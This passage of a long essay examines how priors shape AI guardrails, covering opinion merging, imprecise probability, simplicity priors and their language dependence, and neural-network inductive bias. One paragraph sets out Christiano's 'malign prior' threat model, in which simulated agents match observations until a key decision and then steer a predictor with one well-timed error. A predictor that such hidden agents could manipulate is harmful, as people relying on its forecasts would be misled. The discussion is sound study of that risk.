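*A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* raises the most useful challenge for world-model design by asking permissivists how far the permission extends. A designer who accepts that predictions of 0.2% and 4.5% are both reasonable after 20 harmless conversations still needs to know whether one in a billion is reasonable too. Schoenfield's defense works best for a person who relies on her own standards, but a designer who chooses a prior for a guardrail chooses standards for everyone it protects. Those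 people may have no reason to trust her way of weighing evidence over their own.

### How fast a prior washes out

The claim that evidence overrides priors rests on simple arithmetic. When two theories compete, Bayes' rule says that the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If the observations are independent under each theory, the ratios multiply:

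odds after n observations = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

Suppose a skeptic puts the odds against a theory at 1,000 to 1, and each observation favors the theory by 2 to 1. Ten observations multiply the odds in its favor by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the skeptic now thinks the theory slightly more likely than not. Overcoming prior odds of a million to one would take only 20 observations. If each observation favored the theory by only 1.01 to 1, overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 would take 695.

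The table compares the skeptic with someone who starts at even odds and sees the same evidence.

| Observations favoring the theory 2 to 1 | Skeptic's probability | Probability starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

After 20 observations they agree for most purposes, but after five their probabilities are much further apart than when they started, even though both have updated correctly on the same evidence. The ratio between their odds never changes. After 20 observations, the skeptic gives the theory about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and the other person gives it about 1 in a million. If the theory is "this action is safe" and a mistake would be catastrophic, that difference could still determine what they do.

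### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic general result in 1962. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two people give to events in an endless stream of observations, which they watch together. After n observations, define the distance between them as

dₙ = the largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)| over all future events A

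The theorem's main condition is that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. If it holds, the person with probabilities P gives probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. If the two people give probability zero to exactly the same events, each gives probability 1 to their coming to agree, even if their other probabilities start far apart.

The proof tracks the ratio P(first n observations) / Q(first n observations). Under the theorem's condition, the first person is certain that this ratio will converge to a finite positive number. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, further observations barely favor either person's predictions, which is possible only if the two are now predicting nearly the same things.

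The same theorem explains why a Bayesian average can learn the truth. If the correct theory has a prior of w, the average gives every event at least w times the probability that the correct theory gives it. The average therefore never gives zero probability to an event that could happen, and its predictions merge with the correct theory's. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to learning systems. The argument works only if w is above zero, so the correct theory must be in the hypothesis space.

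### Why merging may not help

The theorem does not limit how many observations agreement can take. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with code, simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time and two observers, a skeptic who starts with an 11% probability of heads on the next toss and an optimist who starts with 89%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but dₙ, their largest disagreement, is still 0.23. For example, the skeptic assigns a probability of about 39% to the long-run share of heads being above 64.1%, while the optimist assigns about 62%. Reducing dₙ to 0.01 would take roughly 340,000 tosses.

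Being certain of agreement also doesn't guarantee it. Both people in the simulation spread their priors smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 65%. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore doesn't apply to this coin, although a different theorem shows that they will converge. The philosopher Clark Glymour made a similar complaint about the related claim that Bayesians converge on the truth. He objected that it shows only that they are certain they will reach the truth, which is a fact about their own probabilities.

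The prior also still matters when rival theories agree on all the data so far. The designer who gave delayed harm a prior of 10% predicted a 17.7% risk for the 26th conversation. A colleague who gives that theory only 0.1%, and splits the rest in the same way, predicts 0.3%, so the colleague's guardrail allows the conversation and the designer's blocks it. Observing the 26th conversation would do much to settle their disagreement, but the guardrail is meant to prevent harm in that conversation. For some latent variables, even that test isn't available. The theorem assumes that the evidence eventually settles every event in question, but nobody can determine from a log whether unrecorded harm occurred.

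Evidence can also fail to override the prior because the event is rare. If the risk of a serious harm is 1 in 10,000 conversations under one theory and 1 in a million under another, then 1,000 harmless conversations favor the safer theory by only 1.1 to 1. Overcoming prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against that theory would take about 70,000 harmless conversations. Nobody can collect a record like that for a kind of disaster that has never happened and would end the experiment if it did.

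Finally, evidence may not bring people to agree if they give probability zero to different things. Suppose a designer believes that the risk is constant and gives it a uniform prior, while her colleague allows for delayed harm. They observe 25 harmless conversations, then 1,000 harmful ones. She now predicts harm in the next conversation with 97% probability, and he is almost sure of it. But she gives probability zero to all later conversations being harmful, because she gave no prior weight to a constant rate of exactly 100%, while he is nearly certain that they all will be. More data of the same kind will never reduce this disagreement about the long run.

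Agreement on which events have probability zero is essentially necessary for opinions to merge, as *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows. But Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rationality doesn't require this agreement. When a quantity can take any value in a range, everyone has to give probability zero to some events, and no principle determines which. The condition also doesn't measure how much people disagree. It fails if one person gives an event a probability of zero and another gives it one in a million, but it can hold if they give it 1% and 99%.

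Nielsen and Stewart also describe how shared evidence can push two reasonable people in opposite directions. One polling expert gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election, and another gives it 58%. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks this party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers the probability to 33%, while the second thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises the probability to 67%. Neither expert has ignored the evidence or started with an extreme prior.

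### Testing several priors

Because data are always limited, statisticians need to check how much the prior matters to the case at hand. The simplest method is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with several reasonable priors and compares the results. Sherwood and colleagues did this when they estimated climate sensitivity with two priors. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (Gelman and Hennig, 2015) mentions that analysts can also use deliberately extreme priors to see how far the conclusion moves. If the guardrail blocks the conversation under every prior that anyone would defend, the designers don't need to agree on which prior to use.

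The work of a sensitivity analysis grows quickly with the size of the model. Twenty choices with three reasonable options each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Gilles Celeux warns in *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* (Celeux, Jewson and colleagues, 2017) that complex Bayesian models need deep and demanding sensitivity analyses, and that choosing their priors can become "a sorcerer's apprentice game". Even a complete analysis may show only that the answer depends on the prior, as it does for the chatbot between the 8th and the 98th harmless conversation.

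Analysts use prior predictive simulation to find bad priors before the data come in. They draw a theory at random from the prior, use it to generate imaginary data, and repeat this many times to see which results are likely under the prior. For 20 conversations, the uniform prior makes every number of harmful ones from 0 to 20 equally likely, so it gives a 52% chance that at least ten are harmful. The Jeffreys prior gives a 12.5% chance that all 20 are. No designer would release a chatbot she expected to behave like this, so neither prior describes what she believes, even though both are supposed to express ignorance.

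This check takes little effort and is often revealing, but someone has to judge which simulated data look reasonable. It also can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same simulated data. For example, twenty simulated conversations look the same whether harm never occurs or begins at the 26th conversation.

Some statisticians go further and test the model against the data, then change the prior or the theories if the fit is bad. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended this practice in 2013. A strict subjectivist can't accept it, because for de Finetti the prior must be set before the data arrive and includes every assumption about how they arise. Gelman and Hennig point out that someone who has judged the order of the observations to be irrelevant must keep to that judgment even after seeing twenty zeros, then twenty ones, then ten more zeros. In practice, most people would rather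 give up some coherence and change the model.

### Keeping a set of priors

A more radical approach, called robust Bayes or imprecise probability, uses a set of priors and updates each one separately by Bayes' rule, giving a range of probabilities. One motivation comes from Keynes, who compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of white and black balls with an urn whose mixture is unknown. Assigning a single probability of 50% to drawing a white ball from either urn hides this difference. With a set of priors, the probability for the second urn can range from 0 to 100%.

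For the chatbot, the three priors from the earlier example give risk estimates from 0.2% to 4.5% after 20 harmless conversations. The guardrail's 1% limit falls within that range, so it needs another rule to decide whether to block the conversation. If it uses the highest estimate, it blocks the conversation, just as it would under the uniform prior. Using the lowest is equivalent to choosing the half-and-half prior. The designer still has to choose how cautious to be, but she can now make that choice explicitly.

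She also has to choose the set of priors. Suppose it contains every prior with the weight of two imaginary earlier conversations, divided between harmful and harmless in any proportion. After 20 harmless conversations the range is 0 to 2/22, or 9.1%, and its upper end reaches 1% after 198. If each prior has the weight of ten imaginary conversations, the range after 20 is 0 to 33%, and the upper end takes 990 to reach 1%. If the weight is unbounded, the range stays at 0 to 100%, because for any number of harmless conversations the set contains priors with enough weight to be almost unchanged by them. A wider set avoids some arbitrary assumptions, but its range narrows more slowly or not at all.

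Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the probability that a conversation is harmful lies anywhere between 10% and 90%, and someone tosses an unrelated fair coin. Consider the claim "either the coin lands heads and the conversation is harmful, or it lands tails and the conversation is harmless". Before the toss, the claim has a probability of exactly 50% under every prior in the set. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if the conversation is harmful, so seeing heads widens the claim's probability to a range of 10% to 90%. Seeing tails widens it to the same range.

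White and others take this as evidence against using ranges of probability. A defender can reply that the toss has turned a claim about a coin into a claim about harm, which was uncertain from the start. I find this explanation convincing, but the practical difficulty remains. Before the toss, a guardrail that blocked anything whose highest probability was above 60% would allow an action that depended on this claim. After the toss, it would block the action however the coin landed, even though everyone could have predicted the change.

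### Gelman and Hennig's proposal

Gelman and Hennig think statisticians should mostly stop using the words "objective" and "subjective". Their paper, a 2015 preprint published in a journal with replies in 2017, proposes replacing objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. An analysis can have all of these virtues to some degree, so statisticians don't have to choose between the two camps. Gelman and Hennig praise subjective Bayesians for being honest about opinion and objective Bayesians for trying to justify their priors, but fault both for not allowing the prior to be tested.

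In the chatbot designers' disagreement, a user learns very little from hearing the uniform prior called "objective" and the half-and-half prior "subjective". The user would learn more from knowing which records the designer consulted, which alternatives she tried, and what would make her change the prior. Gelman and Hennig also accept priors that serve the purpose of an analysis, for example by penalizing complicated models, as long as the analyst explains the choice. For de Finetti, a prior expresses only belief, so a designer couldn't switch to the uniform prior merely out of caution.

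Those who replied were mostly sympathetic but doubted that much would change. Julie Josse thought statisticians leave their choices unexplained because the profession doesn't reward explanations, and cited an analysis of microbiome data that could have been done in more than 200 million ways. Jack Jewson objected that using Bayes' rule is itself a choice when the model is only approximate. The rule heavily penalizes a theory for giving a low probability to something that then happens, and an analyst with other purposes might want a different penalty.

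Christian Robert, who seconded the vote of thanks for the paper, called the proposal "far too idealistic" because most users of statistics can't or won't spell out their assumptions. He also pointed out that analysts can disclose only the choices they know they have made. If training sets much of the prior in a large AI system, its designers would have to discover that part before they could disclose it.

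## Simplicity priors and the language in which simplicity is measured

A simplicity prior would make at least one choice easy to disclose, namely the language used to describe theories. Once the designer names that language, a rule gives every theory a prior that halves with each extra bit (a single 0 or 1) in its shortest description. The rule can compare theories that have nothing in common, which Jeffreys's rule can't do. It also largely solves the problem of priors depending on how theories are listed. If someone splits "harm begins late" into ten theories with ten starting points, each description needs about 3.3 extra bits to specify its starting point, so the ten theories together get roughly the weight of the original one.

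The preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is much older than any numerical measure of simplicity. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains that Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information and Chaitin a theory of randomness.

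### Description length as a prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x in a language L is

K_L(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program in L that outputs x

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program that prints the random number must contain nearly all of its digits.

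A theory can also take the form of a program, one that reads the observations so far and computes the probability of the next. The simplicity prior of a theory T is then

P(T) = 2^(−K_L(T))

A theory with a 10-bit description gets a prior of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million.

These priors must not add up to more than 1, so no program may be the beginning of another. Bédard's example is a language with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Someone who writes down coin tosses as bits will start with "0" half the time, with "10" a quarter of the time, and with "110" and "111" an eighth of the time each, which adds up to 1. In general, a fraction 2^(−n) of all endless sequences of tosses begin with a given n-bit program. No sequence can begin with two different programs, so these fractions add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.

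Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a code with exactly those lengths. A designer can therefore turn almost any prior into a simplicity prior by building a language around it. For example, a language in which "never harmful" is one bit long gives that theory a prior of one half, as the designer of the half-and-half prior wanted. Her prior would then look like a consequence of Occam's razor, although she chose the language to fit her opinion.

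Still, a simplicity prior has one clear advantage over a uniform prior, which gives every exact rate a probability of zero. A designer can fix this by hand, as with the half-and-half prior for "never harmful", but as Rathmanner and Hutter point out, she then has to decide which exact rates deserve extra weight. A simplicity prior gives some weight to every rate that a program can compute, and more to rates with shorter programs.

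### Solomonoff's mixture and its error bound

Solomonoff's prior applies directly to strings of observations. It adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce the string:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program that extends one already counted. M(x) is roughly the probability that a computer will print x if its input comes from coin tosses. As Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, a string can have a high prior because a short program produces it or because many programs do.

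Suppose the four codewords above are programs. Program 0 prints zeros forever, 10 prints 0101…, 110 prints 00110011… and 111 prints ones forever. After one zero, three programs remain, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. The two that print another zero next have a combined weight of 5/8, so the predicted probability of a zero is 5/7, or 71%. It rises to 80% after two zeros and 100% after three, but it reaches 100% only because this toy language has so few programs. In a universal language, which can express every computation, there is always a program that prints the zeros seen so far and then a one.

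The argument for predicting with this mixture is that its errors are bounded. If the correct theory has a K-bit description, its prior is 2^(−K), so the mixture always gives the observations at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the correct theory gives them. If the correct theory predicts every bit with certainty, the product of the mixture's probabilities for the bits that occur can never fall below 2^(−K). That product at least halves each time the mixture gives the actual bit a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen at most K times, however long the sequence is.

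When the correct theory is probabilistic, a similar bound applies to the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the correct ones. Their expected total over all predictions is at most K × ln 2. For a theory of 100 bits, that is about 69, which allows about 6,900 predictions that are each wrong by 10 percentage points. Both bounds assume that the correct theory is computable, and neither limits when the errors occur.

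### Two languages, two priors

The bound depends on K, and K depends on the language. The best-known defense of simplicity priors is that the language matters only up to a constant. Suppose somebody writes an interpreter in language B, meaning a program that can run any program written in language A. Putting this interpreter in front of an A program makes it run in B, so no shortest description grows by more than the interpreter's length. The same is true in the other direction, which gives the invariance theorem:

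|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x

The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter and is the same for every x. A constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but a simplicity prior turns differences in length into ratios of probability. The prior odds of T1 against T2 are 2^(K(T2) − K(T1)). Changing the language can lengthen one theory by up to c bits and shorten the other by up to c bits, so it can change the odds by a factor of up to 2^(2c).

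Suppose two theories explain why a user keeps returning to a chatbot. In T1 the cause is insomnia, and in T2 it is a growing dependence on the chatbot. In language A, T1 takes 10 bits to describe and T2 takes 20. Language B has dependence as a primitive, a term that needs no definition, so T2 takes only 8 bits. But B lacks some of the primitives that made T1 short in A, so T1 takes 25.

| | Language A | Language B |
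|---|---|---|
| Length of T1 | 10 bits | 25 bits |
| Length of T2 | 20 bits | 8 bits |
| Prior odds | 1,024 to 1 for T1 | 131,072 to 1 for T2 |
| Observations needed to cancel the odds, at 2 to 1 each | 10 in favor of T2 | 17 in favor of T1 |
| Observations needed to cancel the odds, at 1.1 to 1 each | 73 in favor of T2 | 124 in favor of T1 |

The designers who use these languages both apply Occam's razor correctly, but their odds differ by a factor of 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and shared evidence won't change that factor.

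With an interpreter of only 100 bits, about as long as 12 typed characters, a change of language could shift the odds by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁰. Evidence is often much weaker. For example, twenty harmless conversations favor "never harmful" over the uniform prior by 21 to 1, or 4.4 bits. A change of language that shortened "never harmful" by one typed character, or 8 bits, would favor it as strongly as 255 harmless conversations.

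### The search for a natural language

Some languages are plainly worse than others for measuring simplicity. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, considers a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary computer. He then defines a second computer that prints the string when its input is "0" and runs any ordinary program that is preceded by a "1". Every other program is only one bit longer than before, but the string now has a probability of more than one half. Both computers are universal, and nothing in the mathematics rules out using the second.

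Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such a computer is absurdly biased, and that nobody could build it without already knowing the string. They propose to call a language natural if some agreed reference language has a short interpreter for it. That would rule out Müller's computer, whose interpreter has to contain the million bits. But there is no agreed reference language, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that looking for the most natural one is circular. That admission is hard to reconcile with their description of the resulting prior as "completely objective". The rule also allows smaller biases that can still matter, such as one of 27 bits.

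Müller tried to determine from mathematics alone which computers are natural. He noticed that his bad computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million to imitate the bad one. So he imagined a random walk among all universal computers, in which each random input bit turns the current computer into another one. If the walk settled down, the share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer is. Müller proved that it never settles. He constructed an endless chain of computers that each imitate slightly modified copies of themselves, and a walk that starts at the head of the chain has about a 29% chance of staying in it forever. The method works for some smaller sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set.

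Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Physicists can encode the state of a gas as a string that lists either the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and a program can translate either format into the other. Changing the format amounts to renaming the objects that the strings describe, and it changes which states have short descriptions. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail because of this freedom to rename.

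His argument applies to attempts that use only the mathematics of computers. A designer could still follow Williamson and choose a language that people have found useful, but designers who have learned from different evidence may choose different languages.

Some effects of a simplicity prior are the same in every universal language, but they still build in assumptions about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that use such a prior to predict a whole universe, including their own behavior. The prior favors universes whose agents resemble each other, because those universes have shorter descriptions. The agent therefore starts out treating its own choice to cooperate as some evidence that others will cooperate. This might be a good guess in a world full of copies of the same AI, but the agent makes it before seeing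 any data.

### Why a bad language is worse for an agent

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses a prior over all computable environments that gives simpler ones more probability, and it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody could run it, because it would need unlimited computation, but theorists have used it as a standard for ideal intelligence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and that a bad choice of the language in which simplicity is measured can permanently ruin its behavior.

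One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, starts with any fixed, computable way of behaving, called the dogma. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the dogmatic environment outweighs all the ordinary possibilities by 100 to 1. The agent then expects less than 0.01 from any departure, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. While it obeys, both kinds of environment predict the same observations, so the odds between them never change and the agent never gets evidence against the dogmatic environment.

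This takes very little bias in one direction, since the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run programs from the ordinary one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the dogma, so a simple rule such as "do nothing" requires few. Requiring short interpreters in both directions, which Leike and Hutter discuss as a possible remedy, therefore gives limited protection against simple dogmas. They also note that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of a reference language.

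Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. It scrambles the agent's actions so that the agent expects the same observations over those steps whatever it does, which makes all actions look equally good. Leike and Hutter also show that a well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight, depends just as heavily on the language. In a suitable language, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

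A bad language does less harm to prediction because a predictor sees the next observation whatever it predicted. If the language makes it expect a one and a zero appears, the programs that predicted a one lose weight. Changing the language raises the bound on the number of errors by at most c, and no universal language can make the predictor keep making errors forever on a sequence that a program can compute. An agent rewarded for correct predictions loses this protection if it looks far enough ahead. Leike and Hutter describe a dogma under which AIXI would predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the threat of later punishment has no effect, and it predicts well.

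### Prediction after finite data

The prior proposed for Scientist AI also favors short descriptions. Scientist AI is a predictor without goals, so a dogmatic prior couldn't make it follow a policy to avoid a bad outcome. But the bound on total errors offers little protection when a single error can be disastrous. In a simple example from Leike and Hutter, the shortest program in a language is longer than m bits, and the bound then allows errors on all of the first m predictions.

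A single prediction error can be enough to let a harmful conversation through. Suppose the only two theories are "never harmful" and "harmful from the 26th conversation on", and their descriptions in a plain language take 5 and 15 bits. The 10-bit difference gives prior odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of "never harmful". Both theories predict 25 harmless conversations, so observing them doesn't change the odds. The predicted risk for the 26th is therefore about 0.1%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit allows it. In a language with a primitive for effects that build up, the delayed-harm theory might take only 8 bits. The predicted risk would then be about 11%, and the guardrail would block the conversation.

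If the delayed-harm hypothesis is true, the predictor with the plain language makes exactly one error and then predicts perfectly. That is well within the theorem's limit of 15 errors, but the one error means the guardrail lets through the first conversation that does harm. The bound counts a confident mistake about a serious harm the same as a mistake about the weather. That is reasonable for a forecaster who makes thousands of low-stakes predictions, but a guardrail has to be right about particular cases, some of which come up only once.

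A predictor's advantage over an agent also shrinks when its predictions affect which observations it receives. If a guardrail blocks a conversation, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Each of the three priors in the original chatbot example predicts a risk of at least 25% for the first use. A guardrail that began with one of them and had no other data would block that use and every later one, so it would never observe the harmless conversations that could lower its estimate. This resembles the dogmatic prior, even though the predictor has no goals. Designers can collect data in other ways, such as supervised trials. Leike and Hutter mention adding deliberate exploration for agents, but they warn that it can mean taking actions the agent expects to be harmful or dangerous. For a guardrail, exploration would mean allowing actions that it predicts are harmful.

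In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the worry that a universal prior might favor theories that contain strategic agents. A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve there. If they wanted to influence people who use Solomonoff's prior, they could produce output that matches those people's observations until an important decision and then diverges. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that such programs could control a significant share of the predictions. In an exchange under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic objects that the beings couldn't know which part of their universe serves as the program's output. Christiano replies that they could write to many places at once, and that an ordinary program also needs extra bits to pick out one particular camera on Earth.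 Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes the argument more seriously than he once did, because Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that its own predictor is part of the world. But he lists many obstacles, such as the time evolution takes and the computing power the beings would need, and guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that similar manipulation could affect any honest predictor that takes simulations seriously, whatever its prior. The argument remains speculative, but the error bound doesn't rule it out, because the bound allows a long run of correct predictions followed by one well-timed error.

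### Attempts to justify simplicity

Even if no language is neutral, there may be good reasons to prefer simple theories in whatever reasonable language people use. One reason comes from data compression. Bédard describes a race between eight horses whose chances of winning run from 1/2 down to 1/64. Giving the likely winners short codewords takes an average of 2 bits to report a result, where codewords of equal length would take 3. The best length for an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p). In 1978 Jorma Rissanen used this link to propose the minimum description length principle, which picks the theory with the smallest total

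L(T) + L(D | T)

L(T) is the length of the theory, and L(D | T) is the length of the data when encoded using the theory, which equals log₂(1/P(D | T)). Minimizing L(T) + L(D | T) is the same as maximizing 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T), so the method picks the most probable theory under a simplicity prior.

If a coin lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses, encoding the tosses takes 20 bits under the theory that the coin is fair and 17.6 bits under the theory that it lands heads 70% of the time. But specifying that rate from the 21 possible ones (0 to 20 heads) takes another 4.4 bits, for a total of 22. The fair-coin theory gives the shorter total description, although 70% fits the data better. With 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, specifying a 90% rate takes 10 bits but shortens the encoding of the data from the fair coin's 1,000 bits to 469.

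The minimum description length method protects against overfitting, which means treating chance patterns in the data as real. The statistician Peter Grünwald has defended it as a strategy for learning from limited data that doesn't require the world to be simple. This is probably the most practical defense of Occam's razor. It supports predicting with simple theories when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that a complicated theory is false, and a guardrail may need to account for that theory. The method also doesn't specify which code to use. Later versions pick the code with the smallest worst-case excess length, which for ordinary models with plenty of data agrees closely with the Jeffreys prior. Like that prior, it works best within a single family of theories.

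The philosopher Kevin Kelly offered a different defense of Occam's razor in the 2000s, arguing that it leads to the truth with the fewest changes of mind. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many kinds of harm a chatbot causes, and new kinds can turn up at any time. If she always answers with the number seen so far, she changes her answer only when a new kind appears. Suppose instead that she has seen two kinds and answers "three". If no third kind appears for long enough, she has to go back to "two", because otherwise she would never reach the truth if two is correct. A third kind may then appear, and she has to change her answer again. In the worst case, guessing ahead makes her change her answer one extra time.

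Kelly's argument isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that the simple answer is more likely to be true. For the same reason, it doesn't support any particular prior probability. It also focuses on the number of times an answer changes, which is the wrong measure for a guardrail. Changing an answer twice does little damage, but assuming that the chatbot causes no kinds of harm beyond those already seen could do a lot.

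Solomonoff's error bound shows that a simplicity prior leads to accurate predictions of any sequence that a program can generate, but in 2016 the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued that this gives Occam's razor no real support. If the correct theory has any prior w above zero, the same proof gives a bound of log₂(1/w) errors. A designer could reverse the order of probability among the billion simplest theories, and her predictions would still converge. The proof assumes that the correct theory is computable and has a positive prior, but not that simpler theories have higher priors. According to Sterkenburg, the main assumption behind Solomonoff's method is computability, and calling it simplicity is misleading.

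His objection leaves room for the weaker claim that some kind of simplicity preference is unavoidable. Infinitely many theories can't have equal priors that add up to 1, so any prior over them has to favor some and give most of the rest very little probability. In a language that fits the prior, the favored theories are the simple ones. But this argument doesn't help in choosing between language A and language B.

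Defenders can still point out that the predictions of all Solomonoff's priors eventually converge. By the invariance theorem, for any two of these priors, each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. They therefore give probability zero to the same events, so their predictions merge by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Neth accepts this result but sees a dilemma, because no computer can calculate these priors.

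No program can calculate the complexity of every string, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. The proof is a version of the paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty syllables". If such a program existed, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that longer program would itself be under a million bits long, which contradicts the string's complexity. Real systems therefore have to approximate, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

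Neth shows that the approximations need not agree, using a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, a program can generate a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the prior considers more likely. The prior never gives the next bit a probability above 50%, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. If the prior treats all sequences as equally likely and ties are settled in favor of zero, the sequence is all zeros. Another computable prior may give that sequence a high probability and give a different one a probability of zero. The merging theorem then no longer applies, and by a result of Nielsen and Stewart, at least one of the two priors gives some probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. This removes the reassurance about languages in which "zeros so far, then ones" is simpler than "zeros forever",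 which Neth calls "gruesome" after a puzzle about an invented color called grue.

Designers could accept only approximations that share blind spots, but they would then rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. They could also say that the true prior is the uncomputable one and that the computer only estimates it. Neth doubts that a physical system can have a prior it cannot calculate or act on. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one participant defends a version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. This version keeps the error bound relative to any program within those limits. Another objects that simulating our universe would take far too long, so the correct theory would usually be outside the limits.

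The dilemma means that agreeing on a language wouldn't be enough to determine the prior. Two systems could measure simplicity in the same language but search for short programs in different ways, and end up with different priors that more data might never reconcile. The dilemma doesn't show that two sensible approximations will diverge on real data.

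## The priors that trained neural networks have

Most AI systems today are neural networks, and their designers seldom write down a prior. A neural network computes its output from numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the output fits the data. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well but give different outputs for new cases. Which setting training finds depends on the architecture (how the network's units connect), the starting weights, the algorithm that adjusts them, and how the data is selected and encoded. Machine learning researchers call the resulting preference for some settings over others inductive bias. It acts as a prior whether or not anybody intended it. Even a network trained to follow a written prior can end up with a different one, and in its safety argument LawZero treats the intended prior as separate from the network's starting weights.

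### A prior made of random weights

Researchers can measure part of this bias before any training. They draw the weights at random, as they would at the start of training, and check which function the network computes. Repeating this many times gives a prior over functions:

P(f) = the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f

We can calculate the prior of a tiny network exactly. Suppose a single unit predicts whether a conversation with the chatbot will do harm from two warning signs, a late hour and cancelled plans. It receives a 1 for each sign present and a 0 for each absent, multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds a third number, and predicts harm if the total is above zero. There are 16 possible rules for two signs, so a uniform prior would give each about 6%. The table shows the prior probabilities of some of these rules when we draw both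 weights and the third number from the same bell curve centered on zero, and how they change if the programmer uses 1 for "absent" instead.

| Rule | Prior if 1 means "present" | Prior if 1 means "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Always harmful | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Harmful if the hour is late | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Harmful if both signs are present | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Harmful if at least one sign is present | 4.2% | 1.5% |
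| Harmful if exactly one sign is present | 0% | 0% |

Switching the coding makes "both signs" almost three times as probable, even though the programmer has expressed no opinion about harm. The last rule is outside the hypothesis space, because no choice of the three numbers produces it. Language models depend similarly on tokenisation, the division of text into chunks that the model treats as units. A rule about single letters is harder to express when each chunk holds several letters.

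The training algorithm also favors some solutions over others. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly changes the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 result that, in linear models with at least as many weights as data points, SGD finds the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. Suppose such a model is trained on one late-night conversation that lasted an hour and had a harm score of 2. If the weights start at zero, SGD gives the late hour and the length a weight of 1 each, so the model predicts a score of about 1 for a very short late-night conversation. If the programmer instead enters the length as 60 minutes, the length accounts for nearly the whole score, and the prediction falls to about 0. As in the cube factory example, the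 answer depends on the choice of units.

### Weakening the bias towards simplicity

In larger networks, the prior from random weights strongly favors simple functions. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Ard Louis and a colleague reported this in 2018 and suggested that it explains why networks with far more weights than data points still predict well. They couldn't test the explanation properly, because their networks' preference for simple functions barely changed when they drew the weights differently.

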